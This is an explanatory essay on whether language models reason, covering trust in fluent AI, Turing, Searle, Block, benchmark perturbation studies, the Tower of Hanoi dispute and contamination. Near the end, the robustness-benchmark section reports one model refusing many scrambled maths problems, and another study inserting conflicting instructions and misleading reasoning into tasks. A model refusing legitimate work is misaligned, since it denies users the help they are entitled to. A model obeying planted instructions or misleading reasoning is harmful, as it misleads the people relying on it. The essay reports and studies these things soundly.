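People often take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking. That sign is less reliable for language models, which can write clearly about almost anything. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people AI translations next to the original texts. Some translations were easy to read, while others kept more of the original's content. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they didn't reliably prefer either kind. Their trust in the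 system followed the same pattern.

This suggests that people stop noticing what is missing when the subject is hard for them, though it doesn't prove that fluency made anyone believe a mistake. Mao and colleagues also cite research by Chiesurin and colleagues in which fluent answers that fitted what the user had said could seem more trustworthy even when they didn't match the evidence. The Columbia experiment on AI diagnoses measured the harm more directly. When the diagnosis was wrong, a language model's explanations made people less accurate.

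People do respond to warning signs in an AI's wording. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less weight when the explanation suggested it might be poor.

### What corrects these mistakes

Experience with an AI system helps people judge its accuracy, but slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed by task. As participants saw how well it did, they changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have.

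For example, suppose someone is as confident in an AI as if he had already seen it get 8 out of 10 tasks right. He then sees it get 5 out of the next 10 right. He should now expect it to be right about 65% of the time, since it has in effect got 13 out of 20. If he lowers his estimate only half as much as he should, he will expect 72.5%.

The diagram experiment supports the same conclusion. If a success pays 50 cents, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that works half the time is worth 25. Participants who had seen these two success rates bid 27 and 21 cents, respectively. The bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20, though this may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted that they could.

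People also carry their confidence in an AI from one task to another. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, someone who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. A patient who finds a chatbot good at correcting his letters may therefore trust its medical advice a little more, though the two skills have little in common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

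Presenting the AI as a black box helped more in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, where it more than halved the share of people who used AI for everything. But that experiment was small, and its participants also had 60 rounds of immediate feedback, whereas a patient may not find out for months whether a chatbot's advice was right.

Another possible remedy is for the AI to state how confident it is. This would help if the AI were well calibrated, meaning that it was right 70% of the time when it said it was 70% sure. The experiment with ChatGPT's estimates suggests that people would take such warnings into account. But as long as models are overconfident, asking them for a percentage may only make that overconfidence look more precise.

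### When treating AI like a person works

The questions people find hard are sometimes a good guide to the ones an AI will get wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave questions about everyday cause and effect to 142 people and 46 language models. People got about 71% right, and the models tended to make mistakes on the same questions as people. Someone who expected a model to get wrong the questions he found confusing would often have been right, unlike in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment.

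ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that once leading models have worked out the rules of a game, they generally finish it in about as many moves as a person would. So after seeing that a model understands a game, we can predict how efficiently it will play much as we would for a person.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, even people who used AI for everything could expect about three more correct answers out of 20 than if they had used only humans. In-Mind calls treating AI like a person a "coping strategy" that may often work surprisingly well, but warns that it can hide differences between AI systems.

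It's also hard to know in advance where the strategy will work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even researchers can be misled when a model's answers match people's in one study. They may expect the answers to match in related studies too, but the model may have matched only because the first study was in its training data.

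## How could thinking be told apart from an imitation of it?

People can't tell from conversation alone whether a machine thinks, because in principle a machine could look up every reply in a stored table. No real machine could hold a big enough table, so a language model must work out most of its replies. To find out whether it does this by reasoning, researchers have to give it unfamiliar problems and examine how it computes its answers.

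### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its usual modern form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

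Turing defended the imitation game by pointing out that we can't observe other people's thoughts either. We talk to them and politely assume that they think. He compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". If a machine wrote a sonnet and could explain why "a spring day" wouldn't scan in place of "a summer's day", he thought few people would say it was only parroting.

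A language model has now passed a version of this test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a 2025 experiment, interrogators who had to choose between GPT-4.5 and a real person judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. However, Jones and Bergen, who ran the experiment, had told the model to adopt a humanlike persona. Interrogators also took ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, for the human 23% of the time. Nobody thinks ELIZA reasons, so some of these mistakes reflect how the interrogators judged more than what the machines can do.

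The test also rewards resemblance to people, including their weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about half a minute, and gives an answer that is 100 too low. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine. Turing admitted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he said this needn't trouble us if a machine passed. The objection still matters a good deal for machines that can't pass, such as a chess program that can't hold a conversation.

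### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him papers with Chinese characters on them, which he can't read. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think a Chinese speaker is answering them, but Searle won't understand a word. He concluded that a computer doesn't understand either, since it only follows rules about symbols.

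According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would then house a second mind that does understand Chinese, much as one computer can run another's software. His own failure to understand Chinese wouldn't show that this second mind didn't exist.

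According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection between its symbols and the world, but a robot body could supply one. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only bring him more symbols. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent back were moving an arm.

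Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. But he held that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, and that running a program could never be enough to produce it. If he is right, neither talking to a chatbot nor studying its program can show whether it understands.

But his argument is about understanding, and a system might reason without it. In one story in his paper, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. In another, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Did he eat the hamburger in each story? To answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, and to do as well with thousands of other stories, the rules would have to combine facts about food, anger and money in a way that tracks the truth. That is reasoning, on the rough definition we have been using, whether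 or not anyone in the room understands Chinese.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length, all written in advance by programmers. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

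If the machine has to handle exchanges of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs an entry for every possible exchange. Each word has 10,000 possibilities, so there are 10,000⁵⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ exchanges. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one exchange, the table would cover only one exchange in 10¹²⁰.

Most of these exchanges are gibberish, and Block's machine has to store only the sensible ones. If only 20 of the 10,000 words made sense at each point, there would still be 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, sensible exchanges, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage. Even if it could store a whole exchange in a single bit, it would hold fewer than one in 10⁵¹ of the sensible ones.

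A model could in theory memorise that tiny fraction and fail at everything else. But chatbots regularly give sensible answers to messages nobody has typed before, so they can't be looking up every answer. Training must have compressed the text into something much smaller that also works for new cases.

This excludes pure lookup but not surface imitation, because a very shallow rule can also cover a huge number of cases. A program that suggests an underactive thyroid whenever a message mentions tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold would respond to more messages than anyone could list. It would also give the same response to a man who adds that his thyroid test was normal yesterday, and to one who only wants the message translated into French. A program small enough to exist could use this rule, but it could also work out the diagnosis from what thyroid hormone does, as a doctor could, or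 reach it by a method no doctor has ever used.

Some philosophers think the size of the table is irrelevant. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin says that Block's kind of example was meant only to show that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. He adds that language models show such a system needn't be bigger than the universe. This remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. But Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, much as Krueger argued about the bar exam.

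### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked what a system could learn from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

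The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply plausibly by praising the idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help her.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A system given only words has only one side of this relation, and they argue that it cannot work out the other. Bender later co-wrote the paper that, according to Prospect, dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots".

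Today's chatbots can give advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the chatbots' training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever send each other. But it suggests that enough text about the world can make up for much of the missing contact with it. It also means a good test now has to use a situation nobody has written about.

One reply to the octopus argument is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he had learned the word from a community in which some people can tell them apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since the model learned them from people who had seen elms. If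 so, the octopus might mean something by "bear", but it still wouldn't know how to fight one, just as Putnam couldn't have picked out an elm. A chatbot's word "thyroid" could likewise refer to thyroids even if the chatbot were useless at diagnosis.

Another reply is that many models no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train them on pictures and sound, and have them write programs that a computer runs and checks. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only from the form of language, so it doesn't apply to these models. One of their examples was a model that sees many Java programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs. They argued that this model couldn't learn to run programs itself. Checking a model's programs by running them supplies some of what the model in their example lacked.

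### Seven differences between human and machine judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that pictures and sound don't solve the problem. A model that accepts images receives them as ready-made numerical codes and doesn't explore its surroundings with a body. This is part of the first of seven differences they list between human judgement and that of language models. The table gives their description of each difference and one consequence they draw from it.

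| Difference | People | Language models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounding** | Start from what they perceive and from the people around them | Start from text | A model may read a threat as a neutral statement |
| **Parsing** | Take in a whole situation, including what others intend | Cut text into pieces from a fixed list | A badly placed cut can hide a prefix that means "not" |
| **Experience** | Use memories, learned concepts and an early grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations between words | A model may treat a physically impossible event as plausible |
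| **Motivation** | Have emotions and goals that direct their thinking | Have no goals of their own | Training on human approval changes what a model writes without making it care |
| **Causality** | Reason about what causes what | Rely on correlations | Models do much worse when the causes are unfamiliar or hypothetical |
| **Metacognition** | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer | A model states falsehoods confidently |
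| **Value** | Express what they care about and live with the results | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake | A model can defend a judgement only by writing more plausible text |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A man who types his symptoms into a search engine might find three pages with different explanations, such as a thyroid problem, depression or anaemia, and have to compare them. A chatbot may give him one answer, with no sign that there was anything to compare. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this does harm even when the answer is right, because nobody has evaluated it.

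In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine learning that their doctor has never encountered a human body and has only read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. Quattrociocchi expects they would lose confidence in this doctor, however good the explanations were. He also describes an experiment in which models rated the credibility of news sources much as people did but gave different kinds of reasons.

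The warning about epistemia is serious, and it fits the evidence that people take fluent wording as a sign of accuracy. It would hold even if some of the seven differences turned out not to exist, because people can also accept a well-reasoned answer without checking it.

Some differences are hard to dispute. A chatbot has never felt cold or tired, and it loses nothing if the patient gets worse. But whether it reasons about causes depends on what the network computes, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely heavily on how language models learn. They argue that the models learn only how words follow one another, and that making them larger improves their predictions without changing the kind of process. This infers surface imitation from imitation by origin, which doesn't follow, because a network trained to predict the next symbol can learn to carry digits when it adds.

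They also describe writing as a random walk on a graph. Each word is a point, and the model moves from one point to the next with a certain probability. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, reply that this picture leaves out too much, because the network recalculates the probabilities for each new context, using representations it builds up over many layers.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' own formula allows for this, since it makes each probability depend on all the text so far. By Block's numbers, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible contexts of 50 words, so the network can't store probabilities for them all and has to calculate them when a context comes up. If the model reasons at all, it does so in that calculation, which the image of a walk through a graph doesn't describe. A doctor who types a letter also produces one word after another, and we could draw her letter as a path through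 the same graph.

Their stronger evidence comes from how models behave, such as doing poorly on tasks with unfamiliar causes. But later models may do better on the same tasks, so those results can't show that every language model must lack causal reasoning.

### Are the differences absolute?

Developers can build models that withhold judgement, so the claim that models can't is too strong. People and machines both have limited evidence and need a way to decide when they are confident enough to answer. Suppose a right diagnosis gains one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining to answer scores zero. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering gains *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is above 0.8. Developers can build a chatbot that answers only when its estimated chance of being right is above 80% and otherwise says that it doesn't know. A doctor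 does something similar when she orders a blood test instead of naming an illness.

How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the chatbot estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only half the time, each answer will lose 1.5 points on average. Current models tend to be overconfident, as the experiments on programming tasks showed. Doctors can be overconfident too, so the difference here is one of degree. It may still be large, since a doctor has learned from what happened to her patients, while a chatbot's confidence comes mostly from patterns in its training.

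Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that when a chatbot writes "I'm not sure", it is only producing words and has no inner signal of doubt. We can partly test this by checking whether the chatbot writes "I'm not sure" more often on questions it would have answered wrongly. If it does, something inside it must be tracking its errors, even if it feels no doubt.

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about epistemia and agree that a language model doesn't understand or take responsibility for what it writes. But they object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that has been cut off from its users and from any means of checking its answers. They also think the comparison describes human thinking too favorably. People often mistake correlation for cause, misjudge how sure they should be and invent reasons for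 what they already believed. Much human knowledge is reliable because of written records, repeated experiments and critics who look for mistakes.

By this standard, we should compare the doctor, with her laboratory and colleagues, to a chatbot whose answers someone checks. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does but is still indispensable to astronomy. This is a good reason to think a chatbot can contribute to knowledge without thinking. It leaves open whether the chatbot does think, which still matters to a man who asks it about his symptoms with nobody to check the answer.

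### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take almost the opposite view. In this *Nature* comment, a philosopher, two computer scientists and a specialist in both fields argue that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they write that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge AI the same way.

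Johnson describes three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that leading models meet the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

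They also reject several requirements that critics impose. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, they argue, since people have false memories and biases. It doesn't require a body that moves normally, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor does it require fast learning, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. And to have a model of the world, a system only needs to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

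These replies vary in strength. Hawking's example shows that a person can lose most movement and remain brilliant, but he had learned about the world through a body. One philosopher makes roughly this objection in a comment on Daily Nous, pointing out that Hawking was an embodied human being. Another commenter says that human and machine errors differ in kind. A philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a chatbot's mistakes may be impossible to predict.

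Their definition of general intelligence also shifts. According to another comment, they first define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, then call critics biased for including tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their argument, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and suggests that the question is the bigger problem.

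Their most interesting reply is about world models. Being able to say what would happen if things were different is close to what we have meant by reasoning. Block's machine could do this in principle, because its programmers could have included every such question in its table, but no real machine can have that table. If a model reliably answers such questions about situations nobody has described, shallow rules become a less and less likely explanation. So Chen and colleagues are right that behaviour is evidence, as long as the problems are new enough.

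They may be right about intelligence, but they don't claim that the models think as people do. Johnson reports that they treat the human brain as only one possible design for a mind. The philosopher Paul Thagard also separates the two questions. In 2021 he rated leading AI systems poorly and thought closing the gap with people would probably take centuries. In *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), he says he has "never been so wrong so fast", but also that the new models use different representations and processes from those in human minds.

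### The tests that follow from the dispute

A problem nobody has written about can distinguish a reasoner from a system that repeats familiar associations. Suppose we tell a chatbot about an imaginary gland whose hormone slows the body down, unlike thyroid hormone, which speeds it up. We then ask what happens to someone whose imaginary gland is underactive. That person's body should run too fast, so they will probably feel hot and lose weight. A chatbot that has only learned to connect underactive glands with tiredness and feeling cold will predict those symptoms instead. It could get one such problem right by luck, but it would be unlikely to get hundreds of varied ones right without combining the facts in each.

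This kind of test, which the octopus fails, would satisfy Chen and colleagues. It wouldn't satisfy Block completely, because he thinks the same behaviour can come from different processes. To meet his objection, researchers have to examine the calculation itself. They could look for something in the network that represents whether the imaginary hormone speeds the body up or slows it down. If reversing that representation also reversed the diagnosis, they would have good evidence that the chatbot had used that fact to reach its answer. Searle would still deny that it understood the answer, and no experiment of this kind could prove him wrong.

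To find out whether a chatbot reasons as people do, researchers have to compare its method with people's. People would probably find the imaginary gland harder than the thyroid, and some would give the familiar answer by mistake. If the chatbot got the same versions of the problem wrong for the same reasons, its method would seem similar to theirs. If it solved every version correctly by a calculation that no person could follow, its method would be less like a person's, even though it reasoned about glands better than most people do.

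## Do AI systems reason on problems they have not seen before?

The best AI systems of 2026 have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved, so they can't have been repeating answers from their training. But misleading remarks still cause recent models to make mistakes, and AI agents did badly on open-ended research questions.

### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers can test whether a network has learned to carry digits or has only memorised answers by giving it new sums. They test language models in much the same way. They change the wording or numbers of a familiar problem, keep its structure, and see whether the model's score falls.

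A model that scores lower on altered problems may still be reasoning. Imagine a model that has memorised the answers to 30 out of 100 problems and can work out 70% of the problems it hasn't memorised. It will get 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 of the original problems right, but only 70 of the altered ones. Memorising explains the nine-point drop, but not the 70 answers it still gets right. Altering a problem can also make it harder, for example by making the sums longer, so even a system that reasons may do worse.

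Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested 25 models on new versions of problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Most of the models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

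In another version, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models got right.

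| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to copy the reasoning steps in their training data. Their explanation fits the two small models in the table better than the two large ones. GPT-4o scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed. The early reasoning model o1-preview did about as well on longer problems as on shorter ones, which we wouldn't expect if it were matching each problem to the closest one in its training data.

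Some of the smaller drops may also be due to chance. With only 100 original problems, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about four points. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider the drops from new names and numbers statistically significant for nearly every model, but they acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under the test their critics prefer.

The irrelevant clause caused drops in accuracy far too large to be due to chance. Misunderstanding the question may explain some of the drop, since school problems rarely mention a number the pupil doesn't need. But it can't be the whole explanation for the small models, because two of them did no better after seeing eight other problems whose solutions ignored such a clause.

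### When the right answer is an unlikely one

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict text, would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The paper also reports how well GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, such as one that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so that "cold" becomes "pbyq". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were likely sentences, but only 13% when they were unlikely strings of words.

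Any reliable way of counting to 30 also works for 29, so GPT-4 can't have been counting reliably. But it did more than produce likely text. Nobody could guess a string of unrelated words, so decoding even 13% of them correctly requires some use of the cipher. GPT-4 may have decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with likely words, as a pharmacist might when reading a doctor's bad handwriting.

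*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of these tests with o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. o1 still did substantially better when the answer was probable. Two years later, the effect may be weaker in the leading models, but we can't tell from these experiments.

### Newer models on altered problems

Stronger models now handle most surface changes to a problem well. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the same 100 school problems into 4,473 tests by adding spelling mistakes, strange formatting and irrelevant sentences, among other changes. The stronger models of the four tested handled rewording, misspelling and reformatting well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also ignored the irrelevant sentences, but GPT-4o mini often didn't.

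All four models did badly when the text contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the task. That isn't clearly a failure of reasoning, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. The models also did badly when the question rested on an impossible premise. For instance, a model asked how many eggs Anna has left after giving away 15 of her 12 might do the subtraction without objecting. This looks more like surface imitation, since the model carries out the usual steps without checking whether they make sense. However, none of the four was a leading model by the time Golsefid published the results.

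In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder problems, taken from an American mathematics competition for school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to unscramble it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their scores, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled problems. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%.

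The leading models' success is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. The competition problems were from 2024 and 2025, and scrambling the text didn't change the answers. A model that unscrambled a problem could then have reproduced the published solution from memory.

Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unscrambled problems in a row and marked only the last. The open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. They could evidently solve some of the problems they got wrong in the longer prompt, so a wrong answer doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability.

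Changes that exploit expert knowledge can lower accuracy more. In an example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), an edit to an olympiad problem left the answer the same but cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, from 70% to 20%. This is only one problem, and the organisers were looking for changes that would disrupt the models.

Even recent leading models are easy to mislead. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific tasks that took several turns of conversation. When the researchers inserted misleading reasoning, average accuracy fell from 89% to 38%, and every model lost more than 40 percentage points. A model that reasons well on its own may still follow someone else's bad reasoning, which matters when a patient tells a chatbot his own theory before asking for a diagnosis.

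### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers started a public argument about whether "reasoning" models actually reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on puzzles whose size can be varied, including the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

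To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The method is always the same, so a player who understands it could in principle solve a puzzle of any size.

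The models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks, started to fail at seven or eight, and almost never succeeded with more. As they neared the point where they almost always failed, they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room left in their output limit. Giving them the method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

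*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that writing out thousands of moves tests how much a model can write more than how well it reasons. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of the models in the experiment could write no more than 64,000. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 15 disks needs over 300,000, so no model could have given the full answer. The *Comment* reported that when several models were asked instead for a short program that prints this solution, they nearly always got it right. But this was a preliminary test, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that the models may have memorised one.

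The output limit can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. By the same estimate, an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,500 tokens, and a 10-disk solution about 10,000. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that models usually made their first mistake long before the end. With 8 disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later retested models on up to 8 disks and found that none ran out of tokens.

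Occasional mistakes are a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will finish an 8-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and a 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time. If it gets 99% of moves right, it will finish the 8-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Performance could therefore collapse suddenly even if the model had learned the method and seldom made mistakes.

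Slips don't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 without a mistake with 10 disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If it had been following one method and slipping at a constant rate, it should have got about equally far both times. Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, which removes random variation, and it still failed.

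Another of their puzzles, River Crossing, had a worse flaw. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticised the original experiment for including versions with no solution. A model's failure to solve an impossible puzzle isn't evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to fewer than six actor-agent pairs, but replied that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

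Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence that familiarity matters is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi but couldn't complete the 11 moves of a River Crossing puzzle. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so they seldom appeared in the models' training data. The *Comment* instead argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require searching among many possible moves.

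Later experiments try to separate these kinds of failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives a model the best strategy and makes it write down its next move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of where the disks were. The original dispute couldn't be settled partly because a model can get the final answer wrong either by not understanding the puzzle or by losing track of the disks.

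### Seeing the answers in advance

An AI can also score well because the test problems were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in the competition that Golikov and colleagues used. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier. But the models did worse on the 2025 problems, perhaps because more of the 2024 problems were in their training data.

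Programming tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI can fix real faults in software, and developers have used it widely to compare models. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Having seen problems in training could make a model's score too high, while the faulty tests could make it too low.

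Keeping a test private helps, but an AI developer may still have access to the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI funded. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch was using in the hardest tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the 28, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

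### New games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is harder to pass by memorising because ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores. Under the same standard conditions, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, achieved by GPT-6 Astra.

Under these conditions, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra invented a compact notation for them, such as "extend8 to3", which meant that it should lengthen part of the game's machinery. It also used similar notation to record the rules it had worked out, and it used those rules to plan several moves ahead. This is close to what we mean by reasoning, because a different rule would have led to a different plan.

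Astra scored nearly perfectly with the OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning, which suggests that many of its failures came from losing information rather than from an inability to work out the games. With this software and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won.

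The result has limits too. ARC Prize has published some games of the same type, so developers can train models for this kind of game. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a patient's illness may change while the doctor is still investigating it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knows. Open problems in mathematics are especially useful tests because experts or software can check a new proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own. One was on the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface.

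In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its model Astra had solved or made "substantial progress" on problems that had been open for decades. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People then used Astra to turn its arguments into papers. These results show that Astra can make progress on such problems, but they don't show how often it succeeds, because a company can announce its successes without saying how many other problems it tried.

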